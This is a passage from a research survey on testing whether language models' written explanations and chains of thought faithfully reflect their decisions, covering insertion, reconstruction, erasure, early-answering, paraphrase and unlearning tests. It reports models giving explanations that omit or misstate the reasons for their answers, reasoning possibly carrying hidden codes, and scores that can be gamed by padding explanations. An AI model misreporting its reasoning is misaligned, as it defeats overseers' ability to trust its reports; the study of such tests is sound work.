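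Other results in 2026 are mixed. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people and language models predict follow-up answers before and after reading an explanation, and also found that explanations helped. In August, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reported that ordinary explanations of two Qwen models' behaviour "in the wild" helped none of the five simulators (the models making the predictions), which ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker simulators but hurt the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change their behaviour. The paper suggests that the difference from the positive case may lie in the tasks. A patient record has a short list of features, so an explanation that names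 the important ones tells a predictor a good deal about the next patient.

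## Can edited inputs expose reasons an explanation leaves out?

If editing one part of an input changes a model's answer, the edit is at least part of the reason for the new answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues used this idea to test written explanations. They also proposed building a new input from the explanation and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. Unlike a simulatability score, neither result depends on how well an observer can guess the model's answer.

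### Inserting a word that changes the answer

The counterfactual test inserts a word or a few consecutive words, $W$, into an input $x$ to make a new input $x'$. If the model's prediction changes, the test looks for the inserted words in the explanation of the new prediction, $\hat e'$. The explanation counts as unfaithful if

$$f(x')\ne f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad W\cap\hat e'=\varnothing,$$

where $f$ is the model's prediction. Mentioning any one of the inserted words is enough to pass.

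In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and gave the explanation "Not all men are tall." With "blue" inserted before "suit", it answered "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person," is false and omits "blue", the word that changed the answer.

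Atanasova and colleagues found such words in two ways. The first used an editor, a T5-base model trained to fill gaps of one to three tokens in an input, given the label that the model under test had predicted. During the test, the editor received a different label, so it proposed words that suited that label. It tried four random positions, with four candidates at each. The second method inserted a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, with the same number of attempts.

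The tested models were also T5-base, in the four arrangements that Hase and colleagues defined (one model or two, explaining with or without the label). The table combines the editor's insertions with the random ones and shows the range across the four arrangements.

| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the prediction (%) | Of those, explanation omitted the insertion (%) | Unfaithful explanations found, of all items (%) |
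|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61.15–67.31 | 48.63–58.27 | 31.05–37.04 |
| CoS-E | 56.81–67.45 | 81.77–87.54 | 48.62–59.04 |
| ComVE | 58.10–62.90 | 73.84–83.98 | 42.90–51.90 |

The last column is the product of the other two, so it depends on how easily a model changes its answer as well as on how often its explanations leave out the inserted word. It would also rise if the search tried more words. The middle column is a better guide to the explanations. On CoS-E, more than four in five explanations left out the inserted word. These models learned to explain by imitating people, who rarely have reason to mention an incidental adverb.

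The editor changed more predictions than random insertion in all twelve comparisons. Explanations usually omitted the random words more often than the editor's, perhaps because such words are rare in the datasets. The test detects only the inserted words themselves, so one of the researchers also read the explanations for 100 items per model and found none that referred to the insertion in other words.

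### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The input reconstruction test turns the reasons in an explanation into a new input, $r$, and runs the model on it. If $f(r)\ne f(x)$, the explanation is unfaithful. Like ERASER's sufficiency metric, the test compares the model's prediction from the whole input with its prediction from the rationale alone. But the researcher has to write $r$ instead of cutting it out of the input, and the test records only whether the predicted class changes, so an explanation would pass even if the probability of that class were 0.95 on $x$ and 0.55 on $r$.

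The hard part is turning an explanation into an input that fits the task. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so Atanasova and colleagues used X as the premise and Y as the hypothesis. They did this only when both X and Y were sentences with a subject and a verb, which excludes explanations like "A ragged costume is a disheveled outfit."

In one example, the premise is that people are standing and talking in front of a building with a "HI-POINTE" sign, and the hypothesis is that they "are having a chat before going into the work building." The model answered "neutral" and explained: "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The rebuilt input has the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat." The model labelled this pair "entailment", so its stated reason cannot account for its first answer. A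 better explanation would have pointed out that the premise doesn't include where the people are going.

In ComVE, the model picks which of two sentences is nonsensical. The test then replaces the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", one model correctly picked the second, explaining that "Monkeys have short necks." When it had to choose between "Monkeys have short necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", it picked its own explanation as the nonsensical sentence.

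| Arrangement | e-SNLI: inputs rebuilt (%) | e-SNLI: failures, of all items (%) | ComVE: failures, of all items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RE | 39.49 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
| ST-RE | 39.99 | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| MT-RA | 44.87 | 7.8 | 40.3 |
| ST-RA | 43.32 | 9.3 | 28.5 |

The e-SNLI failures look rare mainly because the templates left more than half of the items untested. Roughly 17% to 24% of the explanations that the researchers could rebuild failed. On ComVE, they could rebuild every item. The two-model arrangements (ST) did better than the one-model arrangements on ComVE and slightly worse on e-SNLI.

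CoS-E explanations follow no pattern that rules could use, so Atanasova and colleagues left that dataset out. They suggest training a model to rewrite the explanations. For instance, it could turn "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking" into the question "What do drunk people have difficulty with?"

Wiegreffe and colleagues objected to sufficiency as a test of written rationales because a good explanation can assume the reader has seen the question, and the same objection applies here. A failure is strong evidence when the model contradicts its own explanation, as in the monkey example, but weaker when the rebuilt input has only lost some context.

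### Explanations that contradict each other

One e-SNLI example pairs the premise "Two women having drinks at the bar" with the hypothesis "Three women are at a bar." A model answered "contradiction" and explained that "Two women are not three women." When the editor inserted "together", the model answered "entailment" and explained that "Two women are three women." The second explanation fails the test because it omits "together", and it also contradicts the first.

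Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such pairs directly. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a reverse model that reads a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis to match.
2. Turn one of the original model's explanations into a contradictory statement, either by removing "not" or by switching to another label's template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep."
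3. Give the reverse model this statement and the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
4. Run the original model on the new pair and check whether its explanation exactly matches a contradictory statement from step 2.

They applied it to a network from the e-SNLI paper that writes an explanation and then infers the label from that explanation alone. Given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the network predicted "entailment" for the hypothesis that he "is outside in the snow", with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the same premise and the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction", with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

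Starting from the 9,824 test pairs in SNLI, the search found 1,044 contradictions, 540 of them distinct. In a hand check of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the 540 would have realistic hypotheses, a success rate of roughly 4.5%. Three manual scans for contradictions found none, so the search is weak evidence of how often users would meet one.

When a model's explanations contradict each other, at least one may be unfaithful, or the model may have reasoned badly and reported its reasoning accurately. For example, a model asked two questions about one photograph might recognise a dog while answering one and miss it while answering the other. "There is a dog" and "There is no dog" would then both be faithful. Bad reasoning is a serious possibility in the snowboarding case, because the network did infer its label from the false sentence. The thesis *Explaining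 Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which has a chapter on this method, therefore treats it as a preliminary step for checking whether a model produces such contradictions at all, before looking for their cause.

Sia and colleagues' test, which rewrites a hypothesis according to an explanation, also looks for inconsistency, but it uses logic to work out what the model should answer next. If a model answers "entailment" because A is the same as B, replacing B with A in the hypothesis should leave the answer unchanged. If it answers "contradiction" because A is not B, the same replacement should change the answer to "entailment". Suppose a picture shows a cat on a sofa, the hypothesis is "The dog is on the sofa", and the explanation is that a cat is not a dog. The model should then accept "The cat is on the sofa." Unlike input reconstruction, this test keeps the original premise, so the new input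 looks much like an ordinary one.

Sia and colleagues checked their score against cases where people had written and labelled the new hypotheses. A good score should separate cases where the model agreed with people from those where it disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is none, the best version of their score reached 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the original label, compared with 0.41 to 0.59 for LAS. These figures exclude items where people's labels differed from what the logic implied. Including those items gave negative results, which Sia and colleagues blamed mostly on poor human explanations.

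### How an insertion can mislead

An inserted word might change an answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the input. If "together" led a model to concentrate on the bar and overlook the number of women, an explanation about the bar would be accurate but would still fail the test. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this, but presume that the explanation should mention the word anyway, because the prediction changed when the word appeared. They suspect that such cases are rare, but did not test this. They also accept that an explanation can omit the inserted word and still be faithful about other factors in the decision.

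Random insertions can also produce odd text, such as "a semi-formal drummer". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises them for often being irrelevant or unlike natural data. The problem is milder than with erasure, because insertion keeps all of the original text.

This test can also miss redundant reasons. If a review already contains a decisive reason for its label, inserting an equally strong one will hardly change the prediction, even if the model uses both. The search for mentions misses synonyms, and it would count "this word is irrelevant to my answer" as a mention. Parcalabescu and Frank object more broadly that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another.

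The most damaging problem is that an explanation that repeats the whole input always passes, because it always contains the inserted word. Nobody would accept such a copy as an explanation, but milder versions occur in practice. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, ran the test on four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, 54.81% of the explanations for changed answers omitted the inserted word. They then had each model revise its explanations three times. The most successful version gave the model the five input words that had mattered most to its answer, according to its attention weights, and the omission rate fell to 36.02%.

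The explanations also grew longer with each revision as the rate fell. Length was not the only cause, since revisions guided by general written criticism became much longer and improved less. But the test never penalises words that don't belong, so telling a model to include five more input words in its explanation will tend to raise the score even if they are the wrong ones.

### Correlating mentions with impact

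Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, argue that a useful explanation must mention influential words more often than words that made no difference. The original test covers only insertions that changed the answer, so it cannot make this comparison. It also counts an insertion as influential only if the answer changes, so raising a class's probability from 49% to 51% counts but raising it from 1% to 49% does not.

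Their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) uses every insertion, including those that did not change the answer. It measures influence as the total variation distance between the class probabilities before and after the insertion, and then computes

$$\text{CCT}=\text{corr}(\text{distance},\ \text{mention}),$$

where mention is 1 if the explanation contains the inserted word and 0 if not. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that mentions are unrelated to influence. In one example, three people ride in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" moved the model's probabilities by a distance of 0.7, and the explanation became "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The reasoning is silly, but the model disclosed the word that swayed it.

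They tested pretrained Llama 2 models, which saw 20 worked examples with human explanations before each question. One of the datasets was ECQA, which has the same kind of commonsense questions as CoS-E but longer explanations that also argue against the wrong options. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model when it explained after answering:

| Dataset | Original test: explanations omitting the influential word (%, lower is better) | CCT (higher is better) |
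|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3 | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1 | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0 | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best score on the original test and the worst on the CCT. Its explanations repeat so much of the question that they mention most inserted words, whether or not those words influence the prediction.

The CCT needs class probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their models. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore replaced the distance with a record of whether the answer changed. They named this version the phi-CCT after the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Across their experiments, it accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT scores, while the original counterfactual test accounted for 9%.

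Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions and gets these results:

| Invented example | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer did not change | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The original test uses only the top row, where 5 of 20 explanations omit the word, so it reports 25% unfaithful. The phi coefficient uses the whole table:

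$$\phi=\frac{15\times40-5\times40}{\sqrt{20\times80\times55\times45}}\approx0.20.$$

This is a weak relationship, because the explanations also mention half of the words that made no difference. Suppose another model's explanations mention 10 of the 20 influential words and only 4 of the other 80. On the original test, its explanations are 50% unfaithful, twice the first model's rate, but phi is 0.52. A mention by the second model tells a reader much more, since 10 of its 14 mentions are of influential words, compared with 15 of 55 for the first.

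Siegel and colleagues also analyze the repetition trick formally, using a hypothetical model that picks its answers at random and repeats its input as the explanation. This model gets a perfect score on the original test, even though what its explanation mentions is unrelated to what influences its answer. When mentions and influence are unrelated, the expected value of the CCT or phi-CCT on a large sample is 0.

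### Length and the balance of insertions

Correlation solves the repetition problem but depends heavily on how often insertions change the answer. Let $t$ be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, $u$ the share of other words that they mention, and $k$ the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others. Then

$$\phi=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(t-u)}{\sqrt{(kt+u)\,\big(k(1-t)+1-u\big)}}.$$

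The selective model in the example has $t=0.5$, $u=0.05$ and $k=0.25$. If only 1.4% of insertions changed its answers, its phi would fall from 0.52 to 0.23, although its explanations would be just as selective. Insertions changed the answers of Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct on ComVE 1.4% of the time.

When influential words are this rare, mentioning a word that had no influence lowers the correlational scores more than omitting an influential one, which favors short explanations. Qwen appeared more faithful on both correlational scores when the prompt asked for concise explanations than when it asked for comprehensive ones. The original test rewards long explanations and the correlational tests tend to reward short ones, so two models' scores may differ only because their explanations usually differ in length.

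Siegel and colleagues address this with a score called F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot $t$ against $u$ for each. They add points for mentioning nothing, at (0, 0), and mentioning everything, at (1, 1). The score is the area under the outermost line through the points. A model whose mentions carry no information scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. If the two explainers in the invented example were one model at two levels of detail, its F-AUROC would be about 0.73, however rare the influential insertions were.

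The study applied these scores to 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. Within a family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC, and all the scores rose with task accuracy. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, let users control the length of explanations but did not clearly make them more informative at a given length.

The finding about scale is encouraging, but it comes from commonsense tasks that have a natural approach. A capable model will probably use that approach, and training to please people will probably lead it to describe the same one. Its explanation can then be right even if the model has no special access to how it decided. Siegel and colleagues make this point and suggest testing models on tasks where the approach that works best is one the model has reason to hide.

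### Removing objects from pictures

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) extended both kinds of test to models that answer questions about images. One model picked a small object in each photograph, an image editor removed it, and automatic filters discarded bad edits, leaving about 5,300 pairs of photographs from two datasets. The researchers ran eight open models on both versions of each photograph, and a language model judged whether the explanations mentioned the removed object.

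The visual version of the original test hardly distinguished the models, which all scored between 0.858 and 0.960. An item fails only if removing an object changes the answer and no explanation mentions that object. Removing a small object rarely changes the answer, so nearly every item passes regardless of the explanation.

The correlational version was more informative. Explanations written after the answer averaged 0.303 on one dataset and 0.264 on the other, compared with 0.200 and 0.129 for chains of thought written before it. The explanations written after the answer scored higher in all 16 comparisons, which is surprising if you expect a chain of thought to be more faithful because it comes first. The earlier Llama 2 results were mixed. At all three model sizes, explanations written after the answer scored higher on e-SNLI and lower on ComVE.

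Some of the gap may come from noise. As a control, the researchers had the editor reproduce 500 photographs without removing anything, and measured how far one model's answer probabilities moved:

| Order of explanation and answer | Average shift, nothing removed | Average shift, object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Chain of thought first | 0.079 | 0.138 |

Removing an object had a clear effect in both cases. But with a chain of thought, a shift more than half as large appeared even when nothing was removed, perhaps because the model wrote a different chain for each image. Shifts unrelated to the object will weaken any correlation with mentions of it. The comparison also covers only chains that the prompt asked for, since the researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could. Even at the better average correlations, around 0.3, whether an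 explanation mentions an object is a weak guide to how much the object mattered.

### Training on the score

The original test would make a poor training target, because a model could learn to copy out its input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a reward based on the phi-CCT. The reward is 1 if the model mentions an insertion that changed its answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, therefore gets only half of the reward.

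The training experiments used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The insertions were either random words or suggestions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", similar to the cues in hint tests of chains of thought. After training, the phi-CCT on new items rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen with random words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 with suggestions. Training on one kind of insertion mostly did not carry over to the other, except that Llama scored 0.178 on suggestions after training only on random words.

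Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, but their explanations still didn't mention the words they could identify as influential. Rewarding the explanations themselves led the models to disclose those words.

The explanations became shorter under this reward, especially when they mentioned no insertion, which is a cautious way to avoid a wrong mention. The models showed no sign of copying more of the prompt. A more serious doubt is that Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential insertions before training and did not update the labels as the models changed, so an insertion that changed the original model's answer may no longer change the trained model's. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the models' decisions drifting towards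 the old labels, but they did not measure how much.

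## How were erasure scores carried over to chains of thought?

The simplest way to use erasure on a language model is to ask it which input words mattered, delete them and run it again. These words are an extractive rationale, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply almost unchanged. A chain of thought is harder to test this way because most of it isn't in the input. Researchers therefore erased or altered the reasoning itself. They cut chains short, inserted mistakes, reworded the chains or replaced them with dots, and later trained models to forget single steps.

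### Erasing the words a model names

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT gave every word an importance score from −1 to 1, either before or after classifying the sentence. The researchers could not see its probabilities, so they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 1 and used that number in the usual formulas. They compared its word scores with those from LIME and occlusion (leave-one-out).

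| Order | Source of word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, then prediction | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| | ChatGPT itself | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Prediction, then scores | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| | ChatGPT itself | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as LIME's and took much less computation. LIME needed an average of 183 altered versions of each sentence, which took about 20 minutes. But the three methods disagreed widely about which words mattered, despite their similar faithfulness scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that either the tests can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods are mediocre and a much better explanation exists. The first possibility seems likely, because ChatGPT's stated confidence hardly changed when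 a single word was removed. The comparison also lacks a random ranking, which ERASER used to show whether a score was meaningful.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, did without confidence numbers. Huang and colleagues had told ChatGPT to do its best even if a sentence made no sense. Madsen and colleagues did the opposite and let the model decline:

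1. Ask the model to classify a text, with "unknown" among the permitted answers, and keep only the texts it gets right.
2. Ask it to list the words without which nobody could determine the answer, and replace those words with a marker for redacted text.
3. Start a new session and ask the original question about the redacted text. The explanation is faithful if the model answers "unknown".

The new session prevents the model from giving the expected answer just because the request for an explanation is still in its context. In a second version, the model itself redacted the text. In a third, the model edited the text to reverse its answer, and the test checked whether the answer did reverse.

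No kind of explanation was reliable across models and tasks. On film reviews, edited texts were the most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. For the largest Llama 2 model, word lists worked only on an entailment task and a set of simple reading questions. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't generally trust such explanations. They treat failures as weaker evidence than passes, since a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. A pass can also mislead, because a model that redacted the whole text would always pass. They did not see this happen, but the check has no penalty for it, just as comprehensiveness alone favours long rationales.

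*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that extracts chosen by models with 2 to 8 billion parameters correlated highly with human judgements but did not always describe the model's decision fully or accurately. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used Madsen and colleagues' check for all three kinds of explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, raises a more basic objection, which is that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. If a model answers "unknown" on one run and "positive" on the next, the same word list passes once and fails once, so a single run can't show whether the list is faithful.

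*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two scores to free-text explanations from four models. The first score averages three checks, one of which deletes keywords that the model named and tests whether it recognises that information is missing. The second adapts the 2024 check. The model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, then reads the new version in a separate session. The original explanation counts as faithful if the answer switches. The two scores gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations. Some of the conflict comes from the cut-off, because the researchers counted only the top quarter on the first score as faithful, however many passed the second. The second score also changes the explanation and not the question, as most tests of chains of thought do.

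### Two scores for a chain

Let $x$ be the question, $t$ the chain of thought and $y$ the model's answer. When the model answers, its full input is the question plus the chain, and the chain is the rationale. ERASER's formulas then become

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(y\mid x,t)-p(y\mid x)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(y\mid x,t)-p(y\mid t).$$

Suppose a model gives its answer to an easy question a probability of 0.98 with the chain and 0.97 without it, so comprehensiveness is 0.01. On a hard question, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.65. In the hard case, the model needed something in the chain to give its answer a high probability.

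When a model gives the same answer without its chain, there are two possible explanations. The model may have got the answer from the question alone, with the chain playing no part. Or it may have used the chain without needing it, like someone who could add 17 and 25 in their head but adds them on paper and reads off the result. The score can't distinguish the two because the run without the chain shows only what the model can do without one. The review with two equally strong phrases has the same ambiguity. Giving the model an incorrect chain can help resolve it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, incorrect chains changed many answers that had stayed the same when the chain was removed, so those models were using chains they didn't need.

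Sufficiency is less useful for chains of thought because of label leakage. A chain usually ends by stating the answer, so a model given only the chain can copy the answer even if the reasoning before it is bad. Removing the last sentence would help, but a chain may still make sense only alongside the question, as the CoS-E explanations did.

Deleting the whole chain causes a milder out-of-distribution problem than erasure did for text classifiers, because a question on its own is an ordinary input for a language model. The problem returns when researchers keep only half the chain or replace it with a row of dots.

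### Four ways to damage a chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed the tests that most later work builds on. Their main model was a 175-billion-parameter assistant, and they sampled 100 chains, averaging four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice datasets. Each test was meant to rule out one way a chain could be unfaithful, and none was meant to be conclusive.

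**Early answering** tests whether the model had settled on its answer before finishing the chain. The researchers cut the chain before the first sentence and after each sentence, and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full chain. They summarised the results as an area over the curve, which is 0 if cutting the chain never changes the answer and grows as more answers change.

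**Adding mistakes** tests the same thing by corrupting the chain. Another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the tested model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The error changed 24% to 20%. The model followed the altered chain to 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

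The table gives both scores, with the model's accuracy.

| Dataset | Early answering (higher means more reliance on the chain) | Added mistakes (same) | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
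| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA and fewer than 10% on the three science datasets. The model relied on its chain more on LogiQA than on any other dataset except AQuA, but the chain raised its accuracy there by only one point. With few exceptions, the model seemed to rely less on the chain on datasets where it could answer more questions without one.

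**Paraphrasing** tests whether a chain contains a hidden code, like those a selector can pass to a predictor. A language model that had not seen the question reworded the first part of the chain, and the tested model finished it. Only the first part was reworded because the last sentences nearly always state the answer. Rewording a faithful chain should not change the answer, whereas the changes made in the first two tests should. Accuracy barely changed, so the information that made chains useful probably wasn't in their exact wording. The test could still miss a code that survives rewording, such as the order of the points.

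The **filler tokens** test checks whether the model benefits just from having more text to process before it answers. It replaces the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain sampled for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any dataset and fell slightly on some, perhaps because long rows of dots were unlike the training data.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. A model could decide that a review is negative because it contains the word "horrendous", and then give that as its reason. The early answering and added mistakes tests would both score that reasoning as less faithful.

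### Does the measure track accuracy?

Lanham and colleagues then compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured only how often a model gave the same answer with and without its chain. The model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest one on seven of the eight datasets. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, answers stayed the same more often as models grew and as the problems got easier. They concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. This conclusion assumes that a model that can reach the same answer without its chain isn't using the chain when it has one.

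Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They found a similar pattern in two of them, but with different turning points. Reliance on the chain peaked at about 1 billion parameters for Pythia models and apparently below 7 billion for Llama 2.

They also noticed that a model too weak for a task may pick the same letter every time. It then gives the same answer with and without a chain, and looks as unfaithful as a strong model that knows the answer. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, ran the model twice without a chain, and divided the original measure by the share of questions on which it chose the same letter both times:

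$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness}=\frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by the chain}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}.$$

After this correction, the measure correlated strongly with accuracy ($R^2=0.74$, compared with 0.025 before). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubted that the measure captures faithfulness at all.

The correction itself produces some of that correlation. Suppose questions have four options. A model that always answers "A" gives the same letter without its chain and after a shuffle, so it scores 1/1 = 1. A model that is always right, with or without a chain, also gives the same letter without its chain, but after a shuffle the right option keeps its letter only about a quarter of the time, so the model scores about 1/0.25 = 4. Dividing by the share of answers that stay the same after a shuffle therefore raises the scores of accurate models, whatever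 they do with their chains. The objection still holds in a simpler form, because a model that needs its chain can't score high on the original measure, and accurate models don't need their chains on easy questions.

Newer models have long since replaced those in both studies, so these results are weak evidence of how current models reason. The measure still can't distinguish reasoning the model didn't need from reasoning it didn't use, and later tests address this problem in different ways.

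### Making a model forget a step

If a model gives the same answer with and without its chain, deleting the chain can't show whether the chain describes how the model got there. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the model instead of the text. For each step in a chain, they:

1. trained a copy of the model to make that step unlikely, with a penalty for changing its other behaviour;
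2. asked the copy the original question without any chain;
3. counted the step as faithful if the answer differed from the original model's.

The chain is faithful if the original model $M$ and the copy $M^{(i)*}$ that has forgotten step $i$ give different answers, $M(x)\ne M^{(i)*}(x)$, for at least one step. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the test applies only when the original model gives the same answer with and without its chain. Chain deletion is uninformative in exactly those cases.

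Suppose a model is asked how to improve health, picks a spa trip, and writes that rest is good for health. If a copy trained to forget this fact picks something else, the model probably relied on the fact, even if it never needed to write it down. Tutek and colleagues checked that their training removed the targeted step but left the models' behaviour on other questions and their MMLU scores largely unchanged. Otherwise, a changed answer might only mean that the training had damaged the model.

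The result shows that the model depends on knowledge stated in the chain, but not that the model read the chain. The test is also lenient, because it counts a ten-step chain as faithful even if only one step changes the answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, therefore use the share of steps that change the answer, which would be 0.1 in this case. They also warn against using the test on mathematics or code. The test trains the model to suppress an informative word in each step, and suppressing "7" or "+" will make the model worse at unrelated problems too. The test also cannot detect reasons that the model used but left out of its chain.

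### Removing one step at a time

Unlearning requires access to a model's weights, which companies rarely give. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used only ordinary queries, at a cost of one or two dollars per model and task. They removed one sentence of a chain at a time and called the share of removals that changed the answer "necessity". They also showed the model one sentence alone, and called the share that recovered the original answer "sufficiency". In their view a chain is faithful if every sentence matters and none is enough alone, so the overall score is

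$$\text{SLRC}=\text{necessity}\times(1-\text{sufficiency}).$$

They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. These are some of the results for film review sentences and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Model | Necessity, reviews (%) | Sufficiency, reviews (%) | Necessity, mathematics (%) | Sufficiency, mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
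| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty call GPT-5.4's reasoning on reviews "decorative". Kimi-K2.5 needed its chain on mathematics problems, answering 2% correctly when told to answer directly and 96% with a chain, but removing any one sentence almost never mattered. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and say that the steps are interchangeable. A simpler explanation is that the sentences overlap. If one line works out that a box holds 12 eggs and the next begins "With 12 eggs in the box", either can be deleted without losing the number. Deleting one sentence at a time then misses evidence the model relies on, for the same reason that leave-one-out scores miss redundant phrases.

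They argue that redundancy can't explain scores as low as GPT-5.4's. If a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, removing a step breaks at most one of them, so necessity is at most $1/k$. By this reasoning, a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a verdict of positive or negative. But the inequality gives an upper limit of 1,000 routes, not a lower one. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because the model can always use the one that remains.

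The highest scores are also doubtful. A review sentence has only two possible labels, so a model that learned nothing from a single step and guessed would match its original answer about half the time. o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time, so either it reversed its verdict almost every time or, more probably, it often failed to give a usable label when its reasoning was incomplete. Basu and Chakraborty do list the assumption that the model treats the shortened chain as genuine.

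Their experiment with artificial reviews is better evidence that the task affects the result. Three models with mostly low necessity scored 3% to 18% when a review contained a single cue, and 28% to 35% when it contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. A model that has to weigh one reason against another is more likely to change its answer when one is removed.

### Following the information

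In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) treat a response as faithful when the prompt $P$ influences the chain of thought $C$ and the chain determines the answer $A$, with no influence going straight from prompt to answer. They require a chain to contain enough to determine the answer ("sufficiency"), leave out nothing in the prompt that affects the answer ("completeness"), and itself affect the answer ("necessity").

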